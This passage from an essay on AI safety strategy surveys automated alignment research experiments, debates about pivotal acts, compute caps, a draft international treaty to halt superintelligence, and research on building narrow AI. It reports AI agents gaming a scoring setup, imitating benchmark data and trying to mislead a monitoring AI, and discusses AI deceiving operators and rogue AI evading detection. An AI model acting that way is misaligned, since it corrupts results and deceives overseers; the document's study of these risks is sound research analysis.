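An AI could also mislead people without meaning to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, warns that AI-produced alignment research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor the AI notice. Alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, so such errors could survive into the final safety assessment and lead developers to confidently release a dangerous system. The paper sets aside deliberate sabotage, and also the case in which the research finds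 no solution, since developers would then at least know that they had failed.

### Ten failures that people can already measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on the kind of alignment research that is easiest to check. The study, carried out partly at Anthropic, covered ten well-known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model.

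Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring AI approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's results, and they repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade them to train on benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

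The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result was closed by training. A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent on a benchmark, for example, has closed (80 − 60)/(100 − 60), or half, of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure by taking a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve all of them. With two benchmarks, closing 50 per cent of one gap and 8 per cent of the other gives √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20 per cent, and failing to improve either one gives zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

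For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure, the trained models did better in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human one, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. They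 suggest that people should choose what to measure, let AI find promising methods and then refine those methods themselves. The AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

There was no clear difference between 30 runs in which the agents were given a human idea to start from and 30 in which they weren't. But every run began with the published literature, so this doesn't show that the agents could do without human research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on the same earlier approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a single test, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap instead of 29.4 per cent.

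A smaller experiment came closer to Carlsmith's plan, because the AI had to train a model slightly more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the test covered only the failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

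Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that the method can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. This is a serious gap in a plan to make much stronger systems safe, since some of those systems' most dangerous failures may be new.

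### Research questions without a score

To find out how AI does when it has no score to improve, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues had used. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, further credit for GPUs and full access to the web, where it could not find the answer. The authors of the original papers then reviewed what it wrote as they would a conference submission. They rejected both papers:

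| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the original authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their $3,000. They also asked AI reviewers for comments, and in dozens of rounds those reviewers never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's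 GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, which may do better. They studied AI research in general, so their results bear only indirectly on alignment.

Still, the two experiments fit Carlsmith's distinction. The same model did well when it could see its score improve and badly when it had to judge its own progress. The rejections are somewhat reassuring because the reviewers easily recognised poor research, but they had already spent months on the same questions. Reviewers of an AI's plan for aligning a superintelligence would not have that advantage, because nobody has worked out how to do it.

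### The dangers of the subject

Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that alignment research is one of the most dangerous jobs anyone could give an AI. He thought it would require an AI so well aligned that a developer who had built one should perform some easier pivotal act first. He would rather use a superintelligence only to design nanomachinery, which he considers less dangerous, though still lethally so. To solve alignment, the AI would have to write code for other AIs and model human psychology in tremendous detail, and the developers of a task-directed AI would try to keep it away from both subjects.

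Ngo suggested that alignment research still meant solving intellectual problems, which seemed safer than trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that everything an AI outputs has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the task. He considered a subject dangerous if an AI that understands it can easily think of harmful strategies. For example, an AI that has worked out how a system could deceive its operators has also worked out how to deceive its own. He expected 98 per cent of any usable solution to be keeping the AI off dangerous topics it didn't need. The other 2 per cent would be getting it to think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a plan that kills everyone. An AI doing alignment research would have to spend much of its time on the topics that Yudkowsky wants it to avoid.

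He later said the AI would also have to understand game theory, computer security and detailed scenarios of AI failure. By contrast, an AI looking for ways to make adult humans more intelligent would need to understand only biology. He thinks even this would probably be fatal.

Soares has a related worry about research itself more than its subject. To do certain kinds of research well, people have to keep asking what they are really trying to achieve, and they sometimes discover that they care about something different from what they assumed. An AI might do the same, and developers would have no particular reason to expect it to settle on something they wanted.

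Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science, and he counts this in favour of giving AI narrower jobs. But today's leading models have already learned about psychology, game theory and computer security from the internet, and he thinks the added risk of having such a model do alignment research is worth taking. This is a reasonable answer for someone choosing a job for an existing model. It is less likely to persuade Yudkowsky, who would not trust such a model with any pivotal task.

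Carlsmith also has in mind a much weaker AI than the superintelligence Yudkowsky was describing, one about as good at alignment research as the best people. Thinking about deception doesn't make human researchers able to take over the world. An AI that works on one experiment may not need long-term goals, even if the whole field has them, and it may not need to know much about its own situation. Researchers are also developing ways to get useful work from models they don't trust, mainly by checking the models' output and limiting what else the models can do.

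All of this assumes that an AI can become capable enough to help before it becomes impossible to control. Carlsmith expects any AI able to escape human control to be capable of expert alignment research too, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. He concludes that somebody will probably have an AI capable of this research for at least a while before people lose control. But that period could be very short, and an AI able to do the research might already be unwilling to do it honestly.

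### A general model with one job

Chen's and Kirgis's researchers were general models working on a single task. They were not narrow in domain, since Claude Opus 4.8 can also discuss history or write software. They also had a good deal of agency, because they chose their own methods and worked towards a goal for days. Their safety therefore depended partly on whether they kept to the task and the rules.

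Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals (a few attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They caution, however, that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring itself.

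Developers might be able to use a narrower system for some alignment research. An AI that improves interpretability tools may need to know a lot about neural networks and little about people. But a system that trains deception out of a chatbot has to recognise deceptive language, and one that helps decide what an AI should value needs to understand people well. Hubinger thought STEM AI couldn't do alignment work at all. The safety of Carlsmith's automated researcher would therefore have to depend mainly on its limited ability, its supervision and its honesty, and only slightly on gaps in its knowledge.

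### Keeping up with capability research

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also help make AI more powerful. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out that many alignment tasks, such as debugging complex code and finding good data, are typical of software and machine learning engineering. Kirgis and colleagues mention that OpenAI has already advertised GPT-5.6 Sol as having saved its researchers several weeks in training a smaller model.

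Carlsmith sees some reasons to think that safety research can keep up. Alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. Companies also want AI that does good work in fields where success is hard to measure, so they have a commercial reason to solve some of the problems that make alignment research hard to check. But they might solve these problems too late. A company might automate capability research first and leave other sciences until its systems had become much more dangerous.

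One commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research* thinks that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research. People can ultimately measure the success of capability research by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but they can judge alignment only by their own fallible opinions. Developers can also try again after failing to make AI more powerful, but might not get another chance after failing to align it. If the commenter is right, working harder on automated alignment research would not remove this difference.

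Even a modest difference in checking time could matter a great deal. Suppose a safety project and a capability project each take 100 days, of which people spend 20 days checking the safety results but only five checking the capability results. If AI does everything except the checking ten times faster, the safety project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days and the capability project takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5. Capability research becomes almost seven times as fast, and safety research less than four times. These figures are invented, and capability researchers often have to wait for large training runs, which would slow them too.

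Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with experiments. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took about half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, and suggest training AI to predict which experiments are worth running.

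Speeding up safety research as much as capability research might not be enough either. If safety research is already too slow, making both ten times faster would leave developers just as unprepared, with less time to notice. Carlsmith thinks rushing through alignment research while AI is rapidly improving itself is extremely dangerous, so he wants developers to hold back capability research even if the automated researchers work well.

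The results would also have to reach other developers. As with Bengio's guardrail, a competitor might ignore a method that made its AI slower or more expensive.

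## The view that institutions must do the decisive part

A law can bind a competitor who would ignore a safer method. Some researchers therefore expect governments, companies and international bodies to make the decisive change, with AI at most helping. The gradualists among them hope many separate improvements will add up to a safe path, and would build AI tools to achieve those improvements sooner. Others want states to agree to stop general AI while keeping narrow AI for medicine, science and industry.

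### Acts and processes

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, set out a gradualist case in two essays in 2022. In the second, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he agrees with much of Yudkowsky's argument. He accepts that nothing weak enough to be passively safe could stop every other AGI project, and that one of those projects will probably cause a catastrophe if the world lets them all continue. But he rejects the conclusion that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should shut down the rest by force. He expects the laboratory to develop other surprising abilities long before it has an AGI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders could then help to regulate the whole industry.

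Critch worries mainly about the harm that a plan for a pivotal act does before anyone carries it out. Rivals would fear that a laboratory planning to destroy everyone's chips might destroy the world by mistake, so they would rush to perform their own pivotal act first. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to break property laws and ignore national borders, and its chief executive might wonder whether one of them would steal a copy of the AI and use it against him. Once the laboratory had a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before its competitors could defend themselves.

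These harms arise only if someone sincerely intends to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky disavows the GPU example, but Critch had met at least a dozen people who were serious about such a plan. He was relieved that, as far as he could tell, none of the successful laboratories were.

Critch still wants a large change of direction, which he calls a pivotal outcome. In a pivotal process, several institutions each do part of the work to bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if companies designed the devices and various states installed them on their own territory. Critch thinks the shared version is safer because the world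 would change piece by piece, and more practical because nobody would have to fear one group's plans for everyone else. He assumes for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough, and he does not predict that people will manage to build it.

Yudkowsky replied in the essay's comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than melting GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. Another commenter suggested that nobody could yet name a politically respectable way to reach a pivotal outcome.

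Other readers discussed whether the devices could work. One argued that engineers can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack, using fixed code, very few outside connections and several computers that compare their results. Another doubted that this would help detect a rogue AI. Nobody knows how to automate detection, so the detector would probably be a large program that takes in a lot of data and needs constant updates, which would give an attacker many ways in. A rogue AI might also keep quiet until it had found computers that the pulses couldn't reach. A false alarm could be serious too, since the pulse might in practice come from a missile, and the suspect computer might be in another country.

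Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work does not make the measures gentler. A country that refuses monitoring faces much the same force whether one laboratory or fifty governments apply it. But states already let one another inspect their weapons sites under treaties, and they would react very differently to a private company that broke in. Critch's argument is therefore strong against a single developer's plans, but it doesn't show that a shared process could be drastic enough.

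### Adding up small improvements

Some gradualists would rely on many imperfect layers of defence, as in a nuclear plant, instead of one drastic step. In a hypothetical example, if five independent safeguards each stopped 80 per cent of the accidents that reached them, only about one in 3,000 accidents (0.2⁵) would get past all five.

Combining several safeguards works only if they fail independently. If they all rely on people noticing when an AI deceives them, an AI that is good enough at deception gets past all of them. The safeguards also have to cover every developer, because even excellent safeguards at nine laboratories don't reduce the risk from a tenth that has none.

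AI could help people build such safeguards and agree on them, as Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought argued in a 2025 essay on AI tools for existential security. They wanted developers to speed up work on forecasting systems and on assistants that help leaders make sense of fast-changing events. They also proposed automated negotiators, which might help laboratories or countries find an alternative to racing, and tools for particular dangers, such as automated alignment research. Even a small head start could matter if it meant a protective tool arrived before the danger it protects against.

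Aguirre describes similar tools. One would trace a claim back to the original data, so that people could see the evidence for it. Another would model what each party to a dispute stands to gain, look for outcomes better for nearly everyone, and help the parties make commitments the others can trust. A city's residents could also tell an AI their views, and anyone could then ask it what millions of them want. He thinks current AI can do this kind of work, but he does not expect the market to produce the tools without help.

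These tools are limited more in their tasks than in their domains, since a mediator has to understand people and whatever they are arguing about. They also aren't pivotal by Yudkowsky's guarded definition, because a better forecast is only one of many influences on whether states sign a treaty.

A tool has a stronger claim to being pivotal if an agreement would fail without it. For example, two rival states may both want to stop building more powerful AI but refuse to agree because neither can check whether the other has stopped. A device that let them check without revealing their secrets would remove that obstacle, and its inventor could say in advance which agreement it would make possible. The states would still take the decisive step. Gradualists do not have to call the device pivotal, but they do need evidence that obstacles like this one, rather than a lack of interest, prevent an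 agreement.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, take a practical version of this approach. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they look for steps worth taking either way. They want the United States to speed up work on verification, make society better able to recover from disruption, and keep international cooperation possible. If automated AI research later crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain more time and more influence in negotiations. China might respond by trying harder to catch up.

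### Aguirre's caps and his three-part test

Aguirre wants governments to set limits now. Software crosses borders easily, but the most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make. He proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, on the total computation behind any AI output. He would also limit a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations per second, about what 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips can do. The total for a small model trained on a larger model's output would include the computation used to train the larger one, so a developer could not get under the cap by copying it.

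When Aguirre wrote this in March 2025, no model had reached 10²⁷. He intends the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and accepts that it is probably too high to prevent an AGI that could do great damage. For that he relies on a test of three properties:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so.
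- Generality is strong if a system can do many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

He considers AlphaFold strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 strong only in generality. The rules would be stricter for a system that is strong in more of these properties. A developer could train a system strong in one without telling anybody. If it was strong in two, the developer would have to register it and, before releasing it, show independent auditors that the risk of major harm was low enough. If it was strong in all three, a regulator would have to approve the safety plan before training began.

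Aguirre would also change liability law, because governments could do this sooner than they could set up a regulator. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove carelessness. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence, and criminal ones in the worst cases. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre hopes companies will then choose not to build full AGI until they can make it safe, because their leaders would be at risk. This might work for a company that expects to be sued, but it would work less well for one that expects AGI to make it too powerful to sue, which is why he also wants a cap.

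### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work on MIRI's technical governance team, and in November 2025 they published the text of a possible treaty, article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Its limits on training are far lower than Aguirre's:

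| Computation used in training | Aguirre's caps | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No reporting | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | No reporting | Only with approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | No reporting | Banned, with some exceptions |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Developer reports it | Banned, with some exceptions |
| Above 10²⁷ | Banned | Banned, with some exceptions |

The MIRI limit is below the amount of computation used to train some models that were already public, such as DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training computation and leave a wide margin. They point out that the Washington Naval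 Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

Members would have 120 days to put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Under good conditions, they can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate they would take a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring starts, but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned training run would be impractical on an undeclared cluster of this size.

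American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run in person, after checking that it used only permitted methods. They would also have to make sure nobody was secretly training on chips meant for running existing models. They could install cameras, measure the site's power use, and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results matched. They could also require connections between chips that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites. Scher and colleagues think the agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

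The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today would need only about 1.2 × 10²² (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴), which sixteen H100s could perform in nine days. The treaty would therefore ban or monitor work on better ways of training general models and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could keep track of it through interviews and whistleblowers.

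The draft also depends on existing models being safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it was obvious that these models could do much to bring about superintelligence. If a model could do AI research by itself, inspectors would have to check what people used it for as well as what they trained, which is much harder. A year later, Fist and colleagues described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. A treaty signed now might therefore need stricter controls than the draft contains.

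### Telling narrow systems from general ones

The MIRI draft mostly avoids having to define a narrow system. Nobody has to show what a model is for if it is below 10²² operations, and some very useful systems are well below that. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so AlphaFold would have taken about 2 × 10²⁰, a fiftieth of the level at which monitoring starts.

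The difficulty comes with larger systems. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴, although the United States or China could veto them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal if it did not advance general ability. But developers often make specialised products by training a general model further. Aguirre expects that a developer with a fixed amount of computation might spend half on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks and nearly human at everything else, so its owner and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether it was a medical system or a general one.

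Aguirre's test has a similar problem. He admits that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. The Claude agents in Chen's alignment experiments would probably count as strong in all three. If so, today's leading models belong in his most restricted category below the cap rather than among the tools he wants to keep.

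A narrow system can also be dangerous. Aguirre suggests stricter rules for an AI with expert knowledge of viruses, even if it can do nothing else and never acts on its own. The MIRI thresholds would not cover a small model of this kind, because they are meant to prevent superintelligence rather than every misuse of AI.

Neither rule separates narrow from general systems cleanly, but a rule that forbids some harmless systems along with the dangerous ones can still be useful. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI. But the people who lose those benefits will keep asking for exceptions, and each exception for a large model weakens the rule.

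### Why MIRI turned to a halt

By its own account, MIRI began in 2000 with nearly the opposite aim: to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but changed their minds as they looked into alignment. Technical research remained MIRI's main work until about 2022 (MIRI, 2025). In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, with an international agreement as one of its goals.

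MIRI changed course because it now thinks that researchers are not on track to solve alignment before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI. A task-directed AI can perform a pivotal act safely only if somebody has aligned it first. A halt doesn't require an aligned AI, but it requires governments to do something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely in 2021. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist yet. MIRI may therefore have become more pessimistic about alignment without becoming much more optimistic about treaties.

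The new strategy conflicts with Yudkowsky's earlier claim that if people could stop every dangerous project without AI, they could do it today. A treaty that worked would be a pivotal act by governments. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders would become willing to act if they understood the danger, so what people can do without AI may change even if the technology for enforcing a treaty stays the same.

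MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Later that year, MIRI published *Meeting the moment* in response to a series of incidents with rogue AI and to calls for a slowdown from chief executives and more than a thousand employees. In another statement, which Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, Scher wrote that people in the policy world had only recently learned of the danger.

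### What to do with the time

A halt only delays the danger. A commenter on a MIRI newsletter (2024) objected that a pause is useful only if people use the extra time for something specific, and asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research on the problems that need solving. Someone replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research.

Under the draft treaty, members might lift the limits once alignment researchers had spent years solving problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. A single project under international monitoring could then go ahead cautiously. Much of today's alignment research would also stay legal. The AI agents in Chen's study trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Even on an H100 at full speed, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, thousands of times fewer than the number that triggers monitoring.

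But researchers would have to work with models that nobody was allowed to make much stronger, and some failures may appear only in stronger models. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody can safely test a plan for aligning a superintelligence, so it is unclear what record of success on weaker models would satisfy him.

He puts more hope in making the researchers more intelligent. If biologists could do this during a halt, the enhanced researchers might solve alignment, or at least be better at noticing when a proposed solution was wrong. He can therefore doubt that today's researchers will solve the problem and still see a halt as a way out. Narrow AI would also have an important role, since the treaty would allow systems that study genes or the brain. These systems would help produce people who might perform a pivotal act, rather than perform one themselves.

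Human enhancement could take decades, which is a reason to plan for a long halt. Scher and colleagues do not include enhancement among their conditions for ending a halt. They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also think governments would need years anyway to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

People who want to automate alignment research hope that a much shorter pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. They think that the first AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, that stronger ones would be more dangerous, and that developers would struggle to tell whether either kind was helping.

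### Who would sign

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. So nearly every country able to build advanced AI would have to join the halt or be unable to continue.

They expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in most others. Members could keep their chips and continue running existing AI, while countries outside the treaty would lose access to new chips and might face sanctions. If that failed, members could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. This is a more direct answer than Critch gave to Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse, and it shows that a shared process can still involve force.

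The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. It probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel developed weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. A similar record would not be good enough if a single superintelligence could destroy humanity.

Some opponents worry that governments would abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first aligned superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only people who expect someone to build superintelligence fairly soon.

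Support for a ban on superintelligence grew in 2026. The campaigner Andrea Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress, describes several signs of this in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. In September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, with cross-party support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. On 3 October, more than 60 popular online creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

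Supporters do not all want the same thing, though. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes several people who want AI tools that cure diseases but no superintelligence. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. A company might satisfy Russell by showing that its next model was safe. Under the MIRI draft, it could not train that model without an exception, even if the model was no larger than those already on sale.

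The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, President Trump has called claims about AI risk a "hoax" and promised not to "stifle" the technology. In September he published an accord in which six American companies agreed to monitor their models, accept outside assessments and meet regularly to improve their safety standards. The meetings could help the companies coordinate without breaking competition law, and the accord leaves room for later legislation. It is a modest example of several institutions sharing the work, but it does not require any company to slow down.

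MIRI has also collected official Chinese statements that, in its view, show a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. For China and the United States, agreeing to discuss governance is a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors into their data centres.

Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that governments begin with transparency and trust-building measures, then move towards the full treaty as support grows. Gradualists could back the same first steps, whether or not they wanted a halt. But the longer governments take to reach the treaty, the harder it becomes to enforce, because more countries acquire chips, training takes less computation, and the models already in use become more capable.

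## Whether strong ability can be confined to one domain

The caps and treaties described above would leave people with narrow AI, so how much they would give up depends on how capable a narrow system can be. The hope of a pivotal system that is good at engineering but not at deception also depends on this.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes two possibilities. A general model may be a large collection of circuits that each do one kind of task. Developers could then copy the circuits for one subject into a smaller network, which should be as good at that subject as the original. Or the model's intelligence may come from "a single unified algorithm" that it applies to everything. A narrow system as strong as a general one would then be hard to build, because whatever made it strong would also work on other subjects. Hubinger's STEM AI needs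 something close to the first possibility, and Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars predicts something close to the second.

It may also be possible to confine strong ability to one domain only partly. Different skills could depend on some of the same simpler ones, as algebra and bookkeeping both depend on arithmetic. A narrow system would then need those simpler skills, and its safety would depend on what else those skills let it do.

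### Skills that build on one another

Michaud and colleagues studied this with an artificial puzzle about parity, which is whether a set of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each example is a string of zeros and ones. The first four digits are switches and the other 64 are data. Each switch has its own fixed set of four data digits, and the network must learn from examples which digits they are. When one switch is on, the correct answer is the parity of its four digits. When all four are on, it is the parity of all sixteen.

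Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct method, such as one that uses fifteen of the sixteen relevant digits, does no better than chance. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. The problem becomes vastly harder as the number of relevant digits grows, even though a network doesn't try the combinations one at a time.

Forty networks were trained on a mixture of the four simple problems and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined problem within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. Another forty networks were trained only on the combined problem, and none learned it within two billion examples.

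The successful networks probably succeeded by first learning the four simple parities and then combining them. If three of the four sets are odd, the total is odd, so a network that has learned the simple parities never has to find sixteen digits at once. Networks with only one hidden layer are less able to work in two steps. They learned much more slowly, and 19 out of 40 succeeded.

A developer who wants one narrow skill may therefore have to train a system on other things first. This may partly explain why large general models do so well at many narrow jobs. But the extra training in this experiment was not very broad, since every added example taught a component of the final skill. A system for designing proteins might similarly need to learn a lot of chemistry, but nothing here suggests that it would need to understand people. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and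 point out that self-driving cars do not have to learn from a large body of text.

### Cutting a narrow system out of a general one

If developers have to train a system broadly, they could still try to remove unwanted skills afterwards. Michaud and colleagues tried this with networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity problems. Each family had three simple problems and one that combined them. They wanted to keep the ability to solve the first family's combined problem (skill A) and remove the ability to solve the second's (skill B).

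They began with pruning, which means deleting neurons from the network, starting with those that mattered least to skill A. They then trained the network on A for 1,000 more steps to repair the damage. That is too few steps to learn A from nothing, so a network that recovered must have kept some of what it had learned. Even after deleting as many neurons as they could without losing A, they could often recover part of B. The two skills were unrelated but used some of the same neurons. The overlap depended on the random numbers each network started with, and in some networks pruning removed B completely.

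A second method worked better. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on skill A while adding a penalty for every neuron. The penalty is the square root of the sum of the neuron's squared weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections), so a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 has a penalty of √(9 + 16) = 5. Shrinking a neuron by a given amount lowers the penalty equally however small the neuron already is, so training keeps shrinking the neurons that A doesn't need until their weights are close to zero. After 10,000 steps, they could delete more neurons without losing A, and they could not recover B however many they deleted.

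So skills that share neurons can sometimes be separated. These two overlapped because ordinary training did nothing to keep them apart, and a fairly simple change to the training separated them.

The results on more realistic tasks are less clear. In one test, Michaud and colleagues tried to build a small network that recognises handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning a large network consistently produced one with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. They could not do this reliably by training a small network from scratch, or by distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one's outputs.

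They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, into a specialist in Python code. They deleted up to 80 per cent of the neurons in one part of the network and recovered the lost performance with more training on Python. This took much less data than training a specialist of the same size from scratch or distilling one from a larger model. But the penalty that had worked well on the puzzle made Llama slightly worse at Python, and pruning and retraining without it was more efficient. Deleting neurons at random also worked about as well as choosing them carefully, so Llama did not seem to have a separate set of neurons for Python.

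Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the smaller Llama could still do, so their result doesn't show that it had lost any dangerous skills. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap specialized model. They also used a simple method to choose which neurons to delete, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

### Leaving knowledge out, or removing it later

Developers could avoid the problem of removing unwanted knowledge by never teaching it to the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help somebody make a biological weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and filtered that biology out of the training text for some of them.

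The filter first passed any document with fewer than two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of the documents passed. The strictest version discarded the rest, while a milder one used a small language model to check some of them and restored those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than one per cent of the computing power used for training.

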